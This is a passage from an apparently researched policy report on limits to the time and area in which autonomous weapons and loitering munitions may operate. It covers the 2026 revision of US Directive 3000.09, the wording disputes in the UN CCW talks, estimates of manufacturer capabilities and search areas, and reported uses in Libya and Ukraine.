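When Human Rights Watch asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Later that year the department began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Hicks stressed that these were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department had still disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the officials have approved a wide search box, rejected one or waived the review for one.

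### The 2026 order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* also requires a review every year, to keep up with changes in AI. The department's ordinary rules allow a directive to remain in effect for up to ten years. The instruction to update mentions the chain of command and operational authorities, but not limits on time or area.

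A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use" and allow for termination. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on civilians and on American or allied troops, and that an enemy might deliberately provoke such an accident so that the United States would lose its bases abroad.

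Hegseth's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether he met it. The 2023 text was still current in late July, when Just Security published an argument for updating its definitions, but a newer version may have changed or dropped the area limit by December 2026. Readers should check for a replacement before relying on the 2023 wording.

Congress may also put some of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require the review process by law, as Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against a real enemy. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House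 committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in July it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

The Senate draft would require more live human control than the directive does. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, give those operators enough data to monitor what is happening, and include a way to intervene or terminate. Read literally, these requirements would rule out a drone with no antenna, however tightly its operating area and time were limited.

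## What have states agreed in the UN talks?

On 4 September 2026 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus, meaning no government in the room objected. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, including the United States, Russia, China and Türkiye. The report accepts limits on targets, time and area as a way for people to keep control of these weapons, but it sets no maximum area or period and creates no new law. The chair's drafts in 2026 dropped two firmer limits, a defined perimeter and a cap on the number of engagements.

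### One clause through its drafts

The group first listed measures of this kind in paragraph 22 of its 2023 report, as India's delegate recalled in a debate on 1 September 2026. In that paragraph, the group asked states to limit, when necessary, the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. United Nations transcripts of these debates are machine-made and unofficial, and are likely to contain small errors in wording.

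Later in 2023 the CCW's members told the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty, a declaration or something else. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put forward a first rolling text in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists later versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and the clause on limits changed most in the last nine months.

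| Text | Target types, duration, geographical scope | Number of engagements | Defined perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 report, paragraph 22 | Limit when necessary | Only "scale" | No |
| 18 December 2025, Box III, 7B and 7E | Limit so that people can foresee and control the effects | Yes | Yes |
| Draft report of July 2026 (the 5 June text), 38(b) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chair's suggestions of 11 August 2026, 38(b) | Yes | No | No |
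| Final report, September 2026, probably 36(c) | Probably close to the 2023 wording | Probably not | Probably not |

The last row is inferred from two remarks. When the chair presented a revised draft on 3 September, he described what seems to be this clause, by then numbered 37(c), as "in essence" the language of the 2023 report with some clarification added. The next day, Türkiye's delegate referred to the following clause as 36(d), so the numbering had changed again. Delegates were still finishing the text that evening. The exact wording is in the 2026 report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

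### The December 2025 text

The fullest version of the limits is in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. (The initials stand for the expert group and for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Box III starts with prohibitions, including one on using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Point 6 then calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and point 7 lists five measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

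- **7A:** operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- **7B:** ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements
- **7C:** ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention
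- **7D:** ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself
- **7E:** limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, to minimize the likelihood of harm to civilians

The limits in 7B are meant to let people foresee and control the effects, so a commander who has drawn a boundary may still fall short of what 7B requires. In the earlier example of a 50-kilometre square of farmland, a weapon with enough ammunition made an average of 18.5 wrong strikes in six hours. A planner could anticipate that number fairly well, but could hardly claim to control the effects. 7B is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which measures the limits against the commander's own intentions.

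The test still leaves states a lot of discretion. It sets no threshold for "adequately", and because the limits come after "including by", a state could argue that it controls the effects in some other way, for example by using the weapon only over empty sea.

The perimeter in 7E doesn't depend on that argument, since it would be required even over empty sea. Its stated purpose also roughly limits its size, because a commander who draws a zone twice as large as the mission needs has not minimized the danger to civilians. But 7E has no time limit, and it doesn't specify whether the perimeter confines the weapon's flight, its search or its strikes. "Military objects" is also loose enough that it could include a farm truck carrying shells. The ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots both note that earlier drafts restricted weapons to military objectives by nature.

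Because 7D uses "and/or", a self-destruct timer alone satisfies that measure. Even the December text would therefore have accepted a drone with no communications link if its user met the other conditions. The ICRC would accept such a weapon only where supervision is not feasible, a condition the December text does not contain.

Under 7C, only a person can make a significant change to a weapon's zone, so a drone that finds nothing on its two kilometres of road may not move on to the next road. If the weapon's own software could change its time and area limits, those limits would soon stop reflecting a person's judgment.

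### The perimeter and the cap on engagements

The perimeter clause was no longer in the text by the summer of 2026. Stop Killer Robots told the group on 1 September that it regretted the loss, but governments spent far more of that day's debate on the chair's proposal to delete the reference to the number of engagements. The chair said there was no consensus on whether this reference was needed when the text already covered the scale of the operation.

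Germany and South Korea agreed that "scale" was enough. Türkiye argued that nobody can sensibly set a number in advance for an operation in which many drones work together. Czechia said a weapon defending against many incoming threats may need to fire many times within seconds. Italy thought a cap would be ineffective and might lead to a proliferation of systems, presumably because an army could get around a per-weapon limit by buying more weapons. Spain and Russia also welcomed the deletion.

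Ireland, Portugal, Egypt and Mexico wanted to keep the reference, as did Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots. Egypt's delegate called it one of the few "quantifiable and verifiable safeguards" in the text. Counting strikes is much easier for an inspector than judging whether a commander adequately anticipated their effects.

The December text didn't set a number, so the Czech example is a weak objection to it. A navy could have allowed a missile-defence gun hundreds of engagements and a truck-hunting weapon two. A cap of two would limit a reusable weapon over the 50-kilometre square to at most two wrong strikes, instead of an average of 18.5. It would make almost no difference to a loitering munition, which destroys itself in its first strike. To limit a swarm of loitering munitions, the cap would have to cover the whole swarm, and it is unclear from the December wording whether it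 would.

Governments also argued about how strong the remaining limits should be. India wanted states to "adjust" the scale of an operation instead of "restricting" it, which would also allow them to increase it. Russia proposed that scale, targets, duration and area "can be limited". Egypt wanted the clause to name states as responsible and to add "shall" or "should ensure".

These changes arose from a disagreement about whether the measures were requirements or examples. Ireland called them "not optional", and Switzerland insisted that taking concrete measures must not appear optional. South Korea, Czechia and Russia regarded them as examples, and India expected that a state might take only one or two. France thought not every measure was always necessary. On that reading, a state could limit the types of targets, set no particular limit on area, and still say it was following the text.

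The United States preferred a longer list of optional measures. Its delegate doubted that the clauses on changing parameters and on deactivation belonged in a list limited to measures that are always necessary. He did not name the clause on targets, time and area, and said he would discuss the individual measures later.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was already a compromise. Sweden's delegate recalled that many states had first wanted "meaningful human control", which campaigners still use. The longer phrase lets the necessary control vary with the situation, so a gun on a warship and a drone over a village need not have the same supervision. Delegates were still arguing about its meaning a year before the end of the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts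 on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

The United States objected to "context-appropriate" as undefined. In March 2026 it reportedly preferred "good faith human judgement and care", which omits control. Later drafts described the context in a separate paragraph, which names the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. In August the chair also proposed reversing the remaining words to "control and human judgment".

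The reversal determines whether "human" describes the control as well as the judgment. The American delegate argued that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that armies have built automated measures of control into weapons for decades. With a geofence, for example, someone sets the boundary before launch and software then enforces it. Portugal worried that the new word order could allow control without a human in the loop. Egypt feared that a state might treat a weapon as compliant because of its technical controls alone, with human judgment "reduced to an afterthought".

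To balance the change, the chair proposed adding a sentence saying that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly. The word "indirectly" allows for time and area limits. Several states that disliked the reversal, including Spain and Peru, said they could accept it with that sentence added. By 4 September, delegates were referring to "control and human judgment" as the settled phrase.

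### Is one decision before launch enough?

Almost nobody in the debate asked for constant live control. Türkiye wanted the text to rule it out explicitly, and Ireland, Austria, Switzerland and Stop Killer Robots also accepted that people need not control the weapon directly at every moment. They disagreed about whether a person could make one decision before activation and then do nothing more.

Czechia came closest to accepting time and area limits as a substitute for live human control. Its delegate said that people may exercise their judgment during legal review, testing and preparation, and may express it through a target profile, "geographical and temporal limits" and conditions for ending the attack. He added that only people may make the legal assessment. On this view, a commander who studies a road, draws a zone and sets a time limit has exercised the judgment the law requires, provided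 the assessment was sound.

Austria could not accept any wording that implied a single prior authorization would be enough, and wanted the text to mention changing circumstances and reassessment. Switzerland and Brazil also denied that a prior assessment is enough by itself, but made a partly different point. Switzerland wanted states to implement the technical and operational limits so that the assessment affected the weapon. A working geofence could meet Switzerland's demand but would not meet Austria's.

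Ireland proposed rewording the paragraph on control to require that people keep the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects will be lawful, and the capacity to act on that judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland's delegate explained that this would stop a single decision before activation from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely". He argued that such a decision means less the longer a weapon operates alone. The earlier calculation of how fast a commander's information goes out of date supports his argument.

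Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to cut "throughout the operation of the system", which might imply constant oversight. The phrase would matter a great deal to an army whose drones have no antenna, because it would require someone to be able to act on a change of mind after launch, which is impossible without a link. If the phrase were cut, a commander could say that the capacity existed when it was needed, which was when the limits were set.

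Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand welcomed the Irish proposal or were studying it with interest, and France found parts of it promising. South Korea said it needed more time. The United States objected separately to the chair's draft, which allowed indirect control only if people had determined that the use would be lawful. The US delegate argued that existing law requires good-faith judgments but no specific determination of compliance. That position is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that the user must judge every possible strike in advance.

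Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated its interpretation of the report shortly before the group adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgment do not set a new legal standard or require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that the clause on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters "previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation.

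Three days earlier, Türkiye's delegate had explained that this mattered because weapons under jamming or cyberattack must keep enough autonomy to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete the mission. This is the basic military case for time and area limits. But the statement is Türkiye's own interpretation. Other states did not adopt it by joining the consensus, and Austria's position on single authorizations supports the opposite interpretation.

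### Which weapons the text covers

A limit helps only if the text applies to the weapon. Paragraph 25 of the 2026 drafts describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks. The paragraph excludes systems for which personnel have determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Switzerland and Brazil saw a gap here on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland warned that "specific group" could be read to cover all tanks in a populated area over an extended period. Brazil was concerned about time. The fire-and-forget missiles that armies have long used fly only briefly, but a loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or even days while the target's surroundings change. Brazil wanted to exclude a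 system only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

The chair answered the Swiss concern before adoption, stating for the record that a "specific group" means something like a particular formation that the personnel have identified themselves. The text still covers a weapon that chooses its targets from a category or class. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

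His explanation did not address Brazil's loitering munition. Suppose an operator picks out one missile launcher, and a munition searches for it for six hours without a link. A person has chosen the target, but nobody knows who will be beside it when the munition strikes. If the text doesn't cover this weapon, its clauses on duration and area don't apply either, although ordinary IHL still does. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the legal blog EJIL:Talk!, questions the result in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?".

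### What force the text has

The report is not a treaty, which France and Portugal both cited in the last week as a reason for other governments to be flexible. Türkiye recorded that the elements create no new obligations, and that each "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. The prohibitions on indiscriminate weapons and on attacking civilians already bound states before the group met. The limits on time and area are not binding as separate rules. A state that ignored them would break the law only if its attacks also violated the rules on distinction, proportionality or precautions.

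The text may still have some influence. Lawyers who review a new weapon can use the clause as a checklist, and other governments can ask a state how its army limits duration and area, since the state's diplomats accepted that such limits are relevant. The text has less force than Directive 3000.09, which binds the people who buy and use weapons in the US Department of Defense.

Reactions to the final report differed. Ambassador in den Bosch called it "a monumental result" when he presented it to the committee preparing the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. In the same session, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations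 Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Russia welcomed the report and said in the same statement that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

These reactions are compatible because the group agreed on which things a user might limit, but not on how tight the limits should be, whether all of them are necessary, or whether they are enough when nobody can reach the weapon.

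### The November 2026 Review Conference

The report left the next step to the Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had said so in a joint statement.

In October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is a treaty attached to the CCW that binds the states that join it. The plan allowed for fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding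 instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

States have not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The conference told the expert group to keep working on an instrument until 2028 and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate for a binding text. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the result more hopefully, but noted that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

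The group still works by consensus, so states that want a perimeter or a cap on engagements will need the agreement of states that welcomed the cap's removal. Consensus also means that India or Russia cannot weaken the rest of the clause without the agreement of Ireland and Austria. States that favour a treaty could try to negotiate one outside the CCW, where a majority might be enough. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. If Russia and the United States did not join such a treaty, two of the armies most interested in these weapons would remain free to set their own limits.

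## How large are the areas that loitering munitions can search?

The UN expert group accepted that users might limit where and for how long an autonomous weapon operates, but it gave no figures. If a commander sets no tighter limit, the weapon's fuel or battery, its speed and its sensor determine how much ground it can search. Small loitering munitions may stay airborne for half an hour, and the largest for nine hours.

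### Eight weapons compared

Most public figures come from manufacturers, and outsiders can seldom check them. Most entries for the three Israeli weapons in the table come from Israel Aerospace Industries' sales brochures *HARPY* (2025), *MINI HARPY* (2025) and *HAROP* (2025). The Harop's range and top speed come from Al Jundi's *Israel unveils new version of the Harop suicide drone*. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) collects the advertised figures for the Harpy and the Kargu-2. The figures for the Switchblade 600 and the Lancet-3 are round numbers that the makers gave for early versions, and later versions fly further. A dash marks a missing figure.

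| Weapon | Range | Endurance | Speed | Targets | Can it strike without a person's approval? | Can it abort or return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 200 km (radio link) | 9 h | – | Radars that are transmitting | Yes, according to IAI | Breaks off if the radar goes silent, then resumes its search |
| Mini Harpy (Israel) | 100 km | 1 h | 370 km/h | Radars, and fixed or moving targets "of all types" | Yes, as an option | Can abort and attack again |
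| Harop (Israel) | 1,000 km | 9 h | up to 417 km/h | Tanks, air defences, command posts, supply depots, uncrewed boats | IAI advertises it with a human supervisor | Operator can abort |
| Switchblade 600 (US) | about 40 km | about 40 min | about 110 km/h while loitering | Armoured vehicles | Its maker sells it with an operator who picks the target | Operator can abort |
| Lancet-3 (Russia) | about 40 km | about 40 min | 80–110 km/h | Vehicles, artillery, small warships | An operator assigns the mission, and the final dive is automatic | Unclear |
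| Kargu-2 (Türkiye) | 10 km | 30 min | – | Light vehicles, parked aircraft, radars, fuel dumps | Disputed | Operator keeps full control, according to its maker |
| Molniya, AI version (Russia) | – | – | – | Propane tanks, in the Zaporizhzhia attack | Yes, reportedly | Not by a person, since it had no link |
| Bumblebee (used by Ukraine) | – | – | – | Objects that match a stored database | Possibly, since it can work without a pilot | Unclear |

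Range can mean how far a weapon flies or how far its radio reaches. The Harpy's 200 km range is the reach of its communications. The Mini Harpy could cover 370 km in an hour at its listed speed, yet IAI gives it a range of only 100 km. This is probably partly because 370 km/h is a top speed and the weapon needs time to search once it arrives. The limited reach of its radio link may explain the rest of the gap. A weapon in autonomous mode doesn't need that link, so it may be able to reach people beyond its listed range.

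An aircraft can also carry a munition part of the way. The American company Kratos has launched a Switchblade from an uncrewed aircraft, and its officials said this extended the munition's useful range by orders of magnitude.

Endurance figures are also inexact. The brochure lists the Mini Harpy's endurance as one hour, but IAI's website lists at least 80 minutes. If an army relied on the battery to enforce a one-hour limit, the munition could keep flying for 20 minutes or more past it.

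The Mini Harpy also shows why a data sheet can't establish how much human control there is. IAI advertises both "automatic search and engagement" and a "man in the loop" to avoid collateral damage, so the same munition might be used with a person approving each strike on one mission and with no human approval on the next.

### Area swept and area within reach

As a weapon flies, its sensor covers a strip of ground:

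**area swept = sensor width × speed × time**

A drone that scans a strip one kilometre wide at 100 km/h for two hours sweeps 1 × 100 × 2 = 200 km². It covers this maximum area only if it never scans the same place twice. A drone that flies at random scans some places more than once and misses others, so the share of a zone that it covers is roughly 1 − e^(−area swept / area of zone). In a 200 km² zone, that is about 63%.

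The width of the strip depends on the drone's height and its camera's field of view. *UVision Hero-120*, a reference page on an Israeli loitering munition, gives a usual height of 360 to 900 metres. Assuming a 60-degree field of view, the strip is about 420 metres wide at 360 metres and 1,040 metres wide at 900 metres.

A drone that flies higher covers more ground, but objects appear smaller in its images. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, a six-metre truck seen from 900 metres is about 11 pixels long. That may be enough to detect a vehicle, but it gives little detail for telling an army truck from a farm truck. From 360 metres, the truck is about 28 pixels long, but the drone sweeps only about 83 km² in two hours. A commander who wants better identification has to accept a slower search or send more drones.

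A drone can reach a far larger area than it can sweep. In two hours at 100 km/h, a drone that doesn't need to return can end up anywhere within 200 km of its launch point. That circle covers about 126,000 km², slightly less than Greece and about 630 times the area the drone can sweep. The drone can fly in any direction but sweeps only the ground along its route. Doubling its flight time doubles the area it can sweep and quadruples the area it can reach.

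Time spent flying to the zone further reduces the area a drone can search. If the zone is 150 km from the launch point, the drone in the example has half an hour left when it arrives, enough to sweep 50 km².

Long-range weapons can reach a much larger area than they can search in one flight. The Harop's range of 1,000 km gives it a circle of about 3.1 million km², five times the area of Ukraine. If it searched for all nine hours of its flight, at an assumed speed of 150 km/h and with an assumed strip width of one kilometre, it would sweep at most 1,350 km², less than a two-thousandth of the circle.

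Without a zone, the commander would have to know about civilians throughout the circle, because the drone could search any part of it. If the drone is confined to a zone of 10 by 10 km, the commander only has to check those 100 km², which the drone in the example could sweep in an hour. The zone therefore removes most of the uncertainty about where a strike could happen, even when the drone has plenty of flying time left.

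Several munitions together can search several times the area that one can. The Polish company WB Group claims that one operator can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once, each with an endurance of an hour. If each scanned a separate one-kilometre-wide strip at 100 km/h, the ten would cover 1,000 km² in that hour, or about 17 km² per minute.

### Searching for radars and searching for trucks

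An anti-radar weapon can detect radar transmissions from much further away than a camera can recognise a vehicle. The online weapons database armsnet quotes the exporter of China's ASN-301, which looks almost identical to the Harpy, as giving a radar search range of 25 km. This is a seller's figure on an obscure site, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. If the weapon can detect radars that far away on both sides, it searches a strip 50 km wide, and in two hours at 100 km/h it would cover 10,000 km² instead of 200 km².

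A short time limit confines an anti-radar weapon less than a camera-guided one, because the anti-radar weapon can search a large zone in minutes. The main protection is the target profile. Before launch, the Harpy's operators enter the frequency bands it should look for, and the ASN-301 reportedly accepts up to eight preset types of radar. Ordinary vehicles such as farm trucks do not transmit like air-defence radars, so a well-chosen profile leaves few things on land that the weapon could mistake for a target. Operators still need to choose the profile carefully, because the ASN-301's band, 2 to 16 gigahertz, also includes the navigation radars of merchant ships and the radars that guide airliners.

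A radar crew can also sometimes stop an anti-radar weapon by switching off their transmitter, after which the Harpy can break off its attack and go back to searching. A truck driver has no similar way to stop a weapon that targets vehicles. But the Harpy has no camera, so it cannot detect a family living next to the antenna.

IAI advertises that soldiers can launch the Harpy or the camera-guided Harop without knowing where the target is. The Harop can search a "designated area" for nine hours. Some of its advertised targets are harder to recognise than any radar, since a command post can be in an ordinary house and a supply depot can look like any other warehouse. IAI advertises the Harop with a human supervisor, which suits a weapon with such targets. The Mini Harpy has a camera as well as a radar seeker, but IAI offers it with an option of full autonomy.

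### How loitering munitions affect human control

Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark have done the most detailed public research on this question. Their *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) compiles public information on 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired. All 24 appeared to have some automatic navigation. Most makers advertised that a person approves each strike, and most of the weapons reportedly had a way to abort.

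Makers or analysts also described at least eight of the 24 as having software that recognises targets or objects, including the Kargu-2, two Switchblades and the Russian KUB-BLA. Bode and Watts infer that many such weapons have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets alone. If so, the need for human approval would depend mostly on settings and orders, which an army could change during a war. Officials at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, have said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

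In their account, the Harop's operators first choose the area where it will loiter. Over a communications link, they can then redirect it in flight, inspect the target on video before approving an attack, and call the attack off if the situation changes. Without the link, they can only choose the area.

Bode and Watts argue that the growing range and endurance of loitering munitions make it harder to predict where, when and against whom they will use force. This is true if the user lets the weapon search freely. But a munition that can fly for nine hours and may strike only on two kilometres of road for ten minutes is no less predictable than a small quadcopter under the same limit, provided the limit works. Bode and Watts recommend that states control where and for how long these weapons may operate, in addition to requiring live human assessment of each target. They would also keep autonomous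 loitering munitions out of populated areas.

Defenders of these weapons reply that a munition able to wait and look should spare more civilians than a mortar shell or rocket. That is plausible when a person is watching the video, but otherwise the benefit depends entirely on the detector.

The research relies mainly on brochures, company statements and press reports. These sources are good evidence of what manufacturers claim, but they can't establish which mode soldiers use in battle, as the researchers acknowledge. The Kargu-2's manufacturer changed its claims after a UN report about the weapon's use in Libya.

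### What happened in Libya?

In March 2020 the Libyan government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating troops. The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack targets "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

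The passage is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and it describes what the weapons could do without identifying a strike in which a Kargu-2 did it. It does not show that an autonomous weapon had hunted people for the first time, although many news outlets interpreted it that way. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but it was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. Its list of embargo violations also dates the identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

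STM denied the claim, as Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. But STM had previously advertised both autonomous and manual modes. In a 2018 video, the company said that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates. After the UN report, STM said that the autonomy was only for navigation. Bode and Watts think that the company probably changed its language but not the technology.

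The 2018 video allows for an explanation between the two accounts, in which the drone flies to stored coordinates and explodes there without needing a data link or searching for anything. The panel's word "find" implies a search, but flight logs or software from a wreck would be much better evidence of one than a brochure's wording.

The passage mentions neither a zone nor a time limit. If the soldiers set no limits, the Kargu-2's battery would have ended any search within half an hour, and its range would have kept it inside a circle of about 314 km². That area is small compared with what the Harop can cover, but far too large for anyone to check for civilians during a moving battle.

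The panel also listed a Harpy among the weapons transferred to the Tripoli government's forces. IAI calls the Harpy fully autonomous, so Libya may have had a clearer example of an autonomous weapon than the disputed one.

### What drones do without a pilot in Ukraine

The most common form of autonomy in Ukraine covers only the end of an attack. The Kyiv Independent describes a pilot clicking on a target while the video link still works, and the drone then heading for it even if jamming cuts the link. If the drone locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 100 km/h, it steers itself for 36 seconds. It doesn't search an area, because a person has already picked the target.

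In June 2025, Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify the target, and generally needed some communication, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In January 2026, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, described drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control, and that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone.

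The Ukrainian defence ministry is preparing to buy more modules that guide drones automatically on to moving ground targets. Шподарева reported that the ministry and the state-backed defence innovation cluster Brave1 tested modules from seven manufacturers in September 2026. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. Such software is often separate from the drone. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes packages for recognising targets, navigating and making the final approach that developers can fit to many kinds of drone. An army could therefore make its existing drones do more on their own without designing a new aircraft.

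Some drones can already home in on a target without a pilot first clicking on it. The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* quotes a pilot called Mex, who can set a rough waypoint several kilometres away. When a vehicle comes into view, the software refines the approach and homes in. Its training pictures include cars, trucks and motorcycles, so a civilian car near the waypoint could be in danger if no pilot checks the camera image before impact.

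The defence ministry describes something similar for drones that attack far behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that an operator controls the drone until it reaches a "designated target grid". Onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting, and analyse the surroundings through optical sensors. The description doesn't make clear whether the software looks for one known building or chooses among everything in the grid. In the second case, the drone would be searching a zone.

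The clearest account of a free search is the test that Ukrainian drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described to New Scientist. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Kokhanovskyi said that the drones entered a set area and lost contact with their operator, then looked for targets, analysed them and attacked. The reported deaths and damage suggest that the drones hit military targets but don't rule out that they also hit something else.

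The same technology may now be spreading. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade uses the Bumblebee drone, made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. With or without a pilot, the drone can pick out an object that matches its database, lock on and attack. A pilot may still have chosen the target before the drone took over, so this is weaker evidence of a free search than the Chasiv Yar account. Радіо Свобода's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) quotes a user who says that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away even when the person cannot see it, in which case the person can hardly check whether the software is right.

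Russia's use is also hard to measure. Three days before the Zaporizhzhia attack, DSnews.ua reported that the Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash claimed Russian forces had begun to use the autonomous Molniya there on a mass scale. Press accounts of the attack called the targeting system experimental. Both could be true, since armies in this war often test new weapons by using them in large numbers.

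Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that software for separate tasks, such as navigation, recognising objects and helping with targeting, is increasingly common at the front. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard told the outlet that drones were not yet fully independent and had autonomy only in single tasks, such as tracking a target or guiding the final approach. Another developer expected adoption to increase within 18 months. The evidence fits their description, as autonomy in the last seconds of an attack is routine and some drones now look for a target around a place that a person has chosen. There is no well-documented case of an army regularly letting drones search for targets over tens or hundreds of square kilometres.

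### Who chooses the area

In the accounts from Ukraine, a person chose at least the place. How much was left to the software varied a great deal.

| Case | What a person chose | What the software did next |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-on before jamming | The target | Followed it |
| Mex's waypoint | A rough position | Recognised a vehicle and homed in |
| Ukrainian long-range drones | A target grid | Took over navigation and targeting |
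| Test near Chasiv Yar | An area | Searched, selected and attacked |
| Zaporizhzhia attack | A petrol station | Selected a tank there |

A waypoint only sets where a search starts. If the drone finds nothing there, the waypoint doesn't stop it from flying on to the next village, so an area limit also needs an outer boundary. A grid square has a boundary, but it protects people outside only if the software blocks strikes beyond it.

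Officials could describe areas of very different sizes as a "designated grid", so the size matters more than the term. The squares on many military maps are one kilometre on a side, and the drone in the earlier example could sweep one in 36 seconds. A square ten kilometres on a side would take it an hour.

The person who chooses may also be quite junior. Mex sets his own waypoints, and a pilot under fire has less time and information than a headquarters to find out who lives near them. But a headquarters may be working from older pictures, and neither arrangement guarantees that someone has checked the whole area.

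Investigators may be able to learn from a weapon's wreckage what its crew had told it to do. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer with readable, unencrypted object-recognition software in wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. If a drone also stored its permitted zone and period in readable form, investigators could compare them with the place and time of the strike. An army could hide a wide zone, or the lack of one, just by encrypting the files.

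## What do the rules on mines show about limits of this kind?

Mines have a much longer public record than loitering munitions. A mine explodes when a person, vehicle or ship sets it off, usually with nobody watching, and the ICRC regards such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Since 1907 governments have tried to limit where mines may lie and how long they may stay dangerous. Most governments eventually gave up on limiting anti-personnel mines and banned them.

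### One hour after losing control

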